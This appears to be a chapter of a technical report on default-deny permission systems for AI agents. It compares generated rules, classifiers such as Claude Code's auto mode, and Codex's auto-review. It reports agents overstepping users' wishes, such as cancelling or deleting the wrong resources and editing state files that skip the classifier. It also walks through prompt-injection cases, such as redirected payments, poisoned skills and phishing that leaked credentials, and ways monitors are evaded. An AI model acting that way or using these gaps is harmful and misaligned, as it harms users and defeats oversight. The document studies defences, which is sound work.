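A scope such as `mail:send` lets an agent email anyone, although most tasks involve only one or two recipients. A tighter permission would name the recipient, so someone would have to write it for each task. The agent's developer doesn't know the task in advance. The user does, but few people would write access rules before asking for an email summary. The agent's model could write the rules, but once it has read a stranger's text, it may write whatever rules the stranger wants.

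In several systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and a set of trusted tool definitions before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against those rules. An injected instruction can still change what the agent asks for, but it arrives too late to affect the first set of rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* likewise advises designers to treat the model as an untrusted actor.

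### Progent and the check on wider permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a particular recipient. Forbid rules apply first. If no rule matches a call, Progent blocks it and returns an error message with an instruction to try something else.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the only known step is finding that email, so the initial rules permit one search, limited to that sender and subject. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs more permissions, and the only reason to grant them is the text of an email from outside. One of the recent messages then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox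 to a stranger, which would also need a new permission.

Progent deals with this by comparing the old rules with the new ones. After a tool returns something relevant, the model can propose a revised set. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can be satisfied, looks for any call that the new rules permit and the old ones don't. If there is none, Progent applies the revision automatically. Otherwise the revision is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can limit the Slack rule to that name without approval. Permission to email the stranger would need approval even if the injected text had led the model to propose it.

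Christodorescu and colleagues discuss the simpler option of erasing the agent's context and writing new rules from scratch. This is secure, but the agent loses the work it has done. They recommend policy languages that let a program work out how a new rule changes the agent's overall privileges, as Progent's solver does.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in task completion. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, but in this test the system approved all of them automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the 1.0% mainly reflects how well the model chose its rules. Attack success was 2.5% when the first set of rules was left unchanged throughout, and zero when a security-conscious reviewer removed bad rules.

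*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that malicious tool results may cause Progent's updates to loosen its rules. This objection is correct if approval is automatic. If a person approves the looser rules, the protection depends on whether that person can tell Alice's request from the stranger's, since both arrive by email.

### Why permission to send money is too broad

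An allowlist of tools can't stop an attacker from redirecting a payment the user asked for. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking. They sorted 629 AgentDojo cases, each pairing a user's task with an attack. In 524 cases, the attack needed at least one tool that the task did not. In 85, it used only the task's own tools and changed an argument, and 42 of those involved banking. The other 20 fit neither description.

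To catch changed arguments, a ToolFence permission covers more than the tool's name. It also sets the stage of the task at which the agent may use the tool, the number of uses, and where each argument must come from:

- A fixed argument must equal a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived argument must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session, such as an account number in a bill.
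- A free argument is one the agent may choose, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

The model that writes these permissions sees the request and the operator-reviewed tool definitions, but never the descriptions from outside tool servers, which may be poisoned. ToolFence also replaces anything the model writes about a tool's effects with the operator's label, so a payment that the model labels as a harmless read is still treated as a payment.

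A deterministic program called the monitor checks each call. It looks for a permission that covers the tool and all its arguments, compares the sensitive values with their required sources, and confirms that the permission applies at the current stage and has a use left. It reserves that use before the call starts, so two calls made at the same moment can't both take it.

Li and colleagues describe the monitor as a guarded coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places and a step can happen only when the right tokens are present. Permissions are one kind of token. The monitor stores tool results separately as evidence, which can supply the value of a derived argument but can never create a permission.

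### A payment of $100

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. The rules let the agent read the bill and make one payment, with the amount fixed at $100 and the recipient derived from the bill, which names BillPay. A message from another source tells the agent to pay Mallory instead. The monitor would handle the following calls, in order, like this:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
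|---|---|---|
| Pay BillPay $100 before reading the bill | Refuse | The named source has not returned anything yet |
| Pay Mallory $100 after reading it | Refuse | Mallory does not appear in the bill |
| Pay BillPay $1,000 | Refuse | The request fixed the amount at $100 |
| Pay BillPay $100 | Allow | Every argument matches and one use remains |
| Pay BillPay $100 again | Refuse | No uses remain |

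The monitor refuses the payment without needing to detect that the message about Mallory is an attack. It would refuse the same payment if the agent had misread a name.

But if the attacker can edit the bill to name Mallory as the recipient, the payment goes through, because the rule checks where a value came from but not whether it is true. A person paying from the same bill would probably make the same mistake.

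Li and colleagues measured the effect of the argument checks by removing them in a test on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of attacks on agents. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while task completion under attack barely changed.

### When the first rules leave something out

If a user asks the agent to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive, the initial rules may permit the reply but omit the search needed to find the file. ToolFence refers the missing permission to a separate model, which receives the user's request and the kind of permission required, including where each argument would come from. If that model approves, the monitor adds the permission, and the agent must propose the call again.

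Without this step, task completion under attack in the ASB test fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. An unprotected agent completed 40.1% under the same attacks, so the agent completed fewer tasks with rules that nobody could extend than with no protection.

ToolFence also stores the kinds of permission it has approved, without their values, and reuses them in later sessions. This halved the number of reviews in the test, but a mistaken approval could carry over to other tasks.

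A simpler design has a model judge every call. In the same test, this let 7.0% of attacks succeed and took 3.6 times as long as running the agent unprotected. Full ToolFence let 5.1% succeed and took 1.8 times as long as the unprotected agent. It was faster because most calls matched an existing permission and needed no model.

### Rules that the user confirms

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the generated rules to the user, who can edit them before the agent calls its first tool. The rules cover commands and tools, file paths, and network destinations. If the user asks the agent to summarise three blog posts and save the result, the rules allow access to the blog's address and the reports folder but forbid shell commands. Operators can add baseline rules that no task can override, such as a ban on reading SSH keys.

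ClawGuard asks the user to approve anything that no rule covers, and refuses it if the user doesn't answer in time. This includes any new site the agent turns out to need halfway through a task, because ClawGuard writes its rules once, at the start.

Even without ClawGuard, ordinary attacks through web pages and files rarely worked on the newest models in the study, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions and in skills (instruction files that give an agent new abilities) worked more often. Across five models, ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks prevented from 62.1% to 89.5% on MCPTox, a test of poisoned tool descriptions, and from 56.7% to 86.7% on SkillInject, a test of malicious skills.

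Some attacks succeeded without breaking any rule. One skill for reviewing websites told the agent to skip the review for sustainable-energy sites and give them a high score. The agent made no forbidden tool call, but the user got a worthless review.

ClawGuard's effect on ordinary work depends on how many approvals the user gives. Agents kept 87.4% of their original task completion when every request for approval was refused, and 95.1% with up to three approvals per task. Without approvals, they kept the lowest share, 78.5%, on web tasks, because these involve more unforeseen destinations.

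The attack tests were also run with every approval request refused, so their results apply to the same setting as the 87.4% figure. A user who approves three actions per task will get more work done, but one of those actions could be an attack.

The quality of the rules probably depends on the model that writes them. Without approvals, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its task completion and GPT-5.4 lost 8.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more precise rules.

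### Rules that trace a destination to its source

A rule can also fit a task without being written for it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which enforces rules that an operator writes in advance in Datalog, a logic programming language. FORGE records every message and tool result that could have influenced an action, so a rule can depend on where the action's arguments came from.

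In one set of rules, an agent that has read untrusted content may send data only to destinations found in the user's request or in a trusted source such as the operator's records. The operator writes this as a denial rule, but it works as default deny because it refuses any destination that doesn't come from one of those sources. A second rule refuses calls with an empty destination field. Without it, FORGE would find no destination to refuse and would allow the call, much as Anthropic's sandbox library once treated an empty allowlist as no restriction.

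The same rule works for every task because it refers to the user's request instead of listing addresses, but it is stricter than ToolFence's derived arguments. If a user asks the agent to reply to whoever wrote a report, and the address appears only in the report, FORGE would refuse. ToolFence could permit the reply by naming the report as the source of the address.

Requests that describe a target without naming it need more rules. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the directory listing and checks that the agent chose the same one. But after the deletion, another file is the largest, so an agent that listed the folder again could keep deleting files. To prevent this, the researchers added a rule that refuses a deletion if any listing from the session points to a different file.

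Palumbo and colleagues chose not to generate rules for each task because nothing guarantees that generated rules match what the user wants. Their own experiment supports this caution, since a model that can misread a detailed policy can also misread a one-line request. A model translated an airline's written customer-service policy into Datalog five times. Each version agreed with a model acting as judge on every decision recorded during its construction, yet success on three new tasks ranged from 67% to 100%. The most common failure was a blocked cancellation. Some translations required a valid reason for every cancellation, although the airline required one only when the customer relied on travel insurance.

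### What the protection costs

All four systems have results on AgentDojo. In this table, an arrow separates the figure without the system from the figure with it:

| System | Agent's model | Attack success | Tasks completed when not under attack | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Approval for 6% of rule revisions |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 63% more time |
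| ClawGuard | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.1% → 0% | 21.6% fewer without approvals, on other benchmarks | About 5% more tokens, averaged over five models |
| FORGE | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 30% more time on average |

The figures on either side of an arrow can be compared with each other, but not with those in other rows, because the tests differed. Progent's test left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. ToolFence's test averaged the results for six phrasings of each attack. ClawGuard's test rebuilt the attacks in another agent framework and used a model to judge whether they had succeeded. In FORGE's test, the agent already had a simple defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Without that reminder, its starting rate was 25.2%, compared with 39.9% in Progent's test of the same version of GPT-4o. None of the four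 papers tested any of the other three systems.

Comparisons within a paper are more informative. The FORGE study also tested having a model choose which tools to allow for each task. With the same reminder, this allowlist let 3.1% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 73.4% of its tasks. FORGE's destination rules lowered attack success to 0.9% but also lowered completion to 62.5%. Giving up 11 percentage points of completion for that reduction in attacks might be reasonable for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that only books meeting rooms. A stricter policy, which bans consequential actions once the agent has untrusted text in its context, let 0.6% of attacks succeed and lowered completion to 33.2%.

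The 0.9% includes attacks that the benchmark counted as successful because the agent attempted the tool calls, although FORGE blocked every one. Without those attacks, the rate was 0.2%. The remaining attacks made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its answer, which no check on tool calls could prevent.

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL, which plans the whole task as a program before it handles untrusted data. Both stopped every AgentDojo attack on Qwen3-max, but CaMeL completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks and took almost 13 times as long as an unprotected agent. The ToolFence team ran this comparison itself, so an independent test would be useful.

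An agent can still complete its task after an action is refused. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%, because agents that were told why an action was refused could often correct their mistake. But the rules in that test came from the airline's own policy, which the agent had to follow to succeed. A personal assistant has no such policy for most of its user's requests.

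### Strands Box and rules that depend on the past

Progent and ClawGuard mostly check one call at a time, but two calls that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent may need to read customer records for one part of its work and contact a website for another, but contacting the website after reading the records could leak them. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes an open-source tool from AWS whose rules can depend on earlier actions.

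Brooker (2026), whose companion post for AWS explains the tool's design, argues that agents are useful because they are persistent and find ways around problems, and that they need a policy and a box for the same reason. Strands Box supplies both. An operating-system sandbox encloses the agent, and actions can leave only through four checkpoints:

- a shell interpreter for commands
- a Python interpreter for code
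- a broker for MCP servers
- a gateway for network traffic

Each checkpoint asks a policy engine, which refuses the action unless a rule permits it. Operators write the rules in a language called Dogwood.

The four checkpoints share one history of events. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a customer-data folder, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it. Other rules can let an agent upload code only after the tests have passed, or limit its payments to $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of looking for another way to post.

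The spending limit caps the loss from an attack but does not stop the attack. It works even if no one knows which payments are legitimate, so an operator can set it once for all tasks.

Like Cloudflare's proxy, the gateway can also insert API keys into requests as they leave, so the agent holds only placeholders.

The history doesn't include what the agent reads in a folder that the operator lets it access directly, because the operating system enforces that access and the policy engine has no record of it. The rule about customer data would then never take effect for that folder. To avoid this, the operator has to leave the folder off the list of direct grants, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

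Strands Box runs commands in its own interpreter. This should help it avoid the kind of flaw that affected Claude Code's filter, which sometimes read a command differently from the shell that ran it. But the interpreters are complicated, and the whole design depends on them. Marc Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box has more code to trust than the alternatives and that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", which could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote this code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and tested it with large numbers of malformed inputs. Help Net Security reports no measurements of attack success or task completion.

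Brooker also concedes that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write. AWS addresses this by supplying a skill that coding agents can use to write them. A model may therefore end up writing these rules too, and an operator who finds them hard to read may miss a mistake. Strands Box is a developer preview for Macs with Apple chips, and AWS plans a Linux version.

### When the request is too vague

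The generated rules all depend on the request containing enough detail. "Pay $100 to the recipient named in this bill" specifies an amount, a source and a number of payments, but "Sort out this month's bills" specifies none of these. For the second request, a model could permit any number of payments to anyone named in the bills folder, and a forged invoice in that folder would then meet every condition. Or it could permit only reading, and the agent would have to ask for approval before each payment. Shi and colleagues list ambiguous requests among Progent's limits because such requests can lead to rules that permit more than the task needs.

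To measure the effect of overly broad permissions, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones from two benchmarks. Permissions that specified only the tool admitted about 89% of the unauthorised calls. Permissions that also specified the arguments' sources, the stage and the number of uses admitted five, or 1.75%, and refused no legitimate calls. The researchers had added many of the unauthorised calls themselves, including repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage, so the proportions might be quite different for real attacks.

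All five remaining calls came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence treats the user's request as the highest authority, so it had no basis for blocking them. A bank might have caught the error by checking whether the account belonged to the landlord, but that information is held outside the agent system.

Even when the user's request is clear, permissions can become too broad if an attacker can influence which ones are added later. ToolFence's worst results were on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread their instructions over search results, emails and calendar entries. Each piece makes the malicious action look more like a necessary step, so the reviewing model may grant a permission that is too broad. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 76.3% to 29.4%, a lower rate than any of the ten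 other defences tested on that model.

Fixed limits that no generated rule can override partly solve this problem. Progent and ClawGuard both support them, and a daily spending limit would work here too. For the vague request about bills, the system could also ask the user which companies to pay and how much. Most people can answer this more reliably than they can judge whether a payment rule is too broad.

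## Approval prompts and the classifier that replaced them in Claude Code

Approval prompts are the usual way to let users permit actions that a default-deny system would otherwise block. Claude Code relied on them for most shell commands until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing them with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may run. To justify the change, Anthropic published figures on how people had used the prompts, along with an experiment comparing people with the classifier.

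### What users did with the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. Attentive users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users weren't paying attention. For comparison, OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it checks. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

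The figures on people removing the prompts are harder to dismiss. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says 5% permitted every shell command and another 43% permitted interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that broad if these are percentages of all active users, or about half did if they are percentages of users who wrote rules. The proportion of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

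A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside its sandbox. One person had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

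An approval prompt also cannot block anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed a repository's contents before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a settings file in the repository contained a hook, and Claude Code ran it at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait to read such files until the user had accepted the folder.

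### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

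The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's name for the classifier system, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both auto mode's classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to only 943. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were probably hard for people to catch too.

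The test's design may make people look less careful than they are at work. The testers had a coding job to finish and none of their own code or credentials at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. However, people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the usage figures show that many developers removed the prompts on their own machines.

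Anthropic did not publish the commands used in the comparison or explain who chose them, which makes it harder to judge how far the design favoured the classifier. If the commands involved kinds of danger that Anthropic's engineers had already written rules for, 89% would overstate how well auto mode handles unfamiliar dangers. The comparison also counted only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

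Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate. Most doubts about the classifier's score don't affect it, because both figures come from people. The decline could partly reflect who the late testers were, since someone who clicks without reading gets through 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared.

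The gap between people and auto mode may differ outside the study, but developers would have to catch dangerous commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match auto mode. Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

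### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, it is the default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor, with a few exceptions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which Claude Code handles an action:

1. The user's own deny, ask and narrow allow rules apply.
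2. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. Edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, need a further check.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user.

While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those for Python or the whole shell. Without this suspension, half of its users might have rules that let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force, and they can still allow a command with a harmful option that the rule's author did not foresee. A setting can send nearly all shell commands to the classifier instead.

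The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not read tool results, where an attacker's text would normally arrive, or Claude's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful. A separate program scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning for Claude when it finds something suspicious.

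The classifier's rules are written in ordinary language, and Anthropic divides them into levels. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, and an administrator can add others. Soft-deny rules cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. An exception in the settings can override a soft-deny rule, and so can a specific request from the user, such as "force-push this branch". A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push.

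The classifier is close to default deny for destinations, since it treats any unlisted repository, storage bucket or domain as external and possibly unsafe. But it is default allow for actions in general, which go ahead unless it matches them to a prohibition. The list of prohibitions had more than 20 entries in March 2026, and later releases added about 30 more, covering changes to DNS records, tunnels to the public internet and other dangers. Ranum would probably call this enumerating badness. However, a model can recognise a forbidden action in a command it has never encountered, so one rule in ordinary language covers much more than one text pattern does.

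After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. In an unattended run, Claude skips the blocked action and continues the task. If the classifier's answer is unreadable, Claude Code fails closed and denies the action.

### Error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March 2026, gives error rates for the classifier's two stages. The first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. In the second, the model reconsiders any flagged action with step-by-step reasoning.

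| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks by about 95%, but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this because frequent interruptions would have defeated the purpose of auto mode. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session with 200 such calls would still have about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. A wrongful block usually requires only a retry.

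The 17% is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to a force-push.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

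Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that average includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. If the classifier originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the reported changes would put its new miss rate on those at nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks, at least those of the same general kind.

### The study that found an 81% miss rate

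*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests designed to leave room for misjudgement. Claude had to cancel jobs on a computing cluster, delete code branches, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others were vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each environment also contained similar targets that Claude was supposed to leave alone.

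Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. When Claude could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows edits in the project folder because developers can review and undo them with version control. That reasoning suits source code better than a file that controls live resources. Such edits accounted for 51 of the 115 misses.

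The classifier checked the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions it checked. In these tests, the right decision often depended on who owned a job or which of two similar names the user meant. Claude could look this up, but the classifier couldn't read the result. Anthropic had accepted this drawback when it withheld tool results from the classifier to protect it from prompt injection.

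The two sets of dangerous actions also had different sources. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later, which probably favoured conspicuous mistakes. Ji and colleagues instead deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs does not contradict Anthropic's.

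Even so, the result is a problem for Anthropic's account of auto mode. Anthropic's March report gave unclear requests to clean up branches and to cancel a job as examples of cases that auto mode would block. In the independent test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs.

Ji and colleagues tested one model on simulated systems and ran each request once. Another model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Anthropic has since added rules against deleting resources that Claude did not create and the user did not name, so auto mode might do better now. Most file edits in the project folder still skip the classifier.

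### Whether a classifier is an acceptable substitute

The objection to auto mode is that it gives up the main benefit of default deny. A classifier permits any action it fails to recognise as harmful, so an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. With approval prompts, the user at least had a chance to stop an action that nobody had foreseen.

Anthropic replies that a strict system does not protect users who have turned it off. If prompts stop 13.6% of dangerous commands and a quarter of sessions skip the prompts, they stop about 10% overall. Broad allow rules would lower that further. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

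Another option is to keep the prompts but show fewer of them. Anthropic's sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, and people might pay more attention to those that remain. The tester study gives this idea only limited support. Fewer prompts would prevent some fatigue, but the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect.

Claude Code also has a strict default-deny mode called `dontAsk`. It refuses any action that would otherwise require a prompt, so a tired user has nothing to approve. Anthropic recommends it for automated scripts whose commands can be listed in advance. For open-ended work, the refusals would probably drive users back to the mode with no checks.

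Some companies combine fixed rules with the classifier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use deny rules to block recursive deletion. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns auto mode off for work on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic chose these success stories about its own product, but they show customers keeping firm limits on the actions they most want to control.

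### When the user supplies the harmful instruction

Auto mode relies heavily on what the user asked for, which is a weakness if an attacker has deceived the user. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of agent defences, checks how auto mode responds to the source of an instruction. When the researchers put the instruction for a tool call in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every call.

Anthropic's phishing exercise exposed the same weakness in February 2026, a month before the report on auto mode. Claude Code gave away an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt, which came in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, hid the harmful instruction among routine setup steps.

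Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment work in this kind of case, such as a network rule that blocks the upload or a file rule that prevents access to the credentials. Approval prompts would probably not have helped much, because the employee had already agreed to run the whole prompt and had no reason to suspect any step in it.

The conclusion may be slightly too strong. A classifier can also ignore the user's intentions, and the hard-deny rule on data exfiltration is meant to make it do so. But the classifier still has to recognise the upload as exfiltration, which a network rule doesn't have to do. A network rule fails if the attacker's address belongs to a permitted service, as it did in the Cowork leak.

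### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI also lets a model replace the user as reviewer, but it keeps the sandbox as the first check. When Codex needs to do something outside its sandbox, a second agent can review the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The user remains the reviewer unless this mode is turned on.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
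|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Most shell commands and network requests; the sandbox is optional | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or its rules |
| An unforeseen command | Runs unless the classifier blocks it | Runs inside the sandbox's limits; needs approval to go beyond them |
| Tool results | Hidden from the classifier | Shown to the reviewer |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

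In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted the user. Over its wider internal use, OpenAI reports about 200 times fewer stops.

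The sandbox therefore limits the damage from most actions without any model judging them. A mistake by the reviewer is still serious because the approved command runs outside the sandbox.

The reviewer reads tool results and can make its own read-only checks, so it could find out who owns a job before Codex cancels it, which might help in cases like those Ji and colleagues tested. But reading tool results can also expose the reviewer to an attacker's text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees. They add that a model that deliberately hides its intentions could get past the reviewer by making a harmful request look harmless or by doing its damage inside the sandbox.

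On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped the user's wishes. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, excluding destructive deletions and data tampering, and 90.2% with them included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not serious, and that their own researchers often agreed with the decision to allow them.

The only direct comparison of the two products comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. This difference is weak evidence of which reviewer is better. Without any reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had almost nothing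 left to stop. Auto-review reduced the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% in full-access mode to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox instead of making the reviewer more lenient. They can let Codex write to a particular folder, or add a rule for one exact test command.

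## Running default deny across an organisation: Codex at OpenAI and GitLab Duo

A developer working alone can adjust a sandbox whenever it blocks their work. In an organisation, many people share one policy, so someone has to decide which limits individuals may change and keep the list of permitted destinations up to date.

### OpenAI's rules for its own staff

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) published parts of the configuration its employees were using in May. Codex's network traffic goes through a proxy that allows requests to expected domains, such as Microsoft's login service and any subdomain of `openai.com`. The proxy blocks `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. Codex needs approval to contact any domain the proxy is not set to allow or block.

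Default deny already blocks unfamiliar domains until someone approves them. The denylist removes the option of approval for the domains on it, so even a user whom an attacker has deceived can't let Codex contact `pastebin.com`.

Administrators set these rules as requirements, which users cannot override. The requirements also limit web search to OpenAI's cache and prevent employees from choosing a mode without a sandbox. OpenAI can give one team a different configuration to test a change before applying it to everyone.

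Two of the published entries look broader than necessary. The wildcard for `openai.com` presumably covers OpenAI's API, which accepts file uploads from any customer. OpenAI makes employees log in to Codex through the company's own workspace, but that doesn't control which API key a script sends. Unless OpenAI has another, unpublished check, this is the same gap that let data leak from Claude Cowork.

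The other entry lets Codex run three `kubectl` commands outside the sandbox without approval. `kubectl` is a tool for managing groups of containers. The three commands only read information, but that information can include stored passwords and log lines triggered by strangers.

Codex's logs record users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and each request the proxy allowed or refused. When security software flags something Codex did, another AI agent reads these logs to work out whether the user asked for it, and a human team reviews that agent's analysis. Since tool results can contain injected instructions, an attacker could try to mislead the agent reading the logs too.

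OpenAI also uses the logs to track how often the network sandbox blocks a request or prompts the user. It has not published the figures, which would show how much the policy interrupts its staff.

### From observed traffic to a working list

A team without an allowlist has to find out which hosts its agents contact. Docker's *Policies* describes a log for the company's agent sandboxes that shows each requested host, whether the sandbox allowed or blocked it, the rule responsible and the number of requests.

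The team can collect this log with the network open or closed. With an open network, a task runs to the end and the log records everything the task contacts, but an injected instruction could send data anywhere, so the machine should hold no real credentials. A closed network is safer, but the team learns more slowly because an installation that needs three hosts may stop at the first refusal, and the team discovers the second host only after permitting the first.

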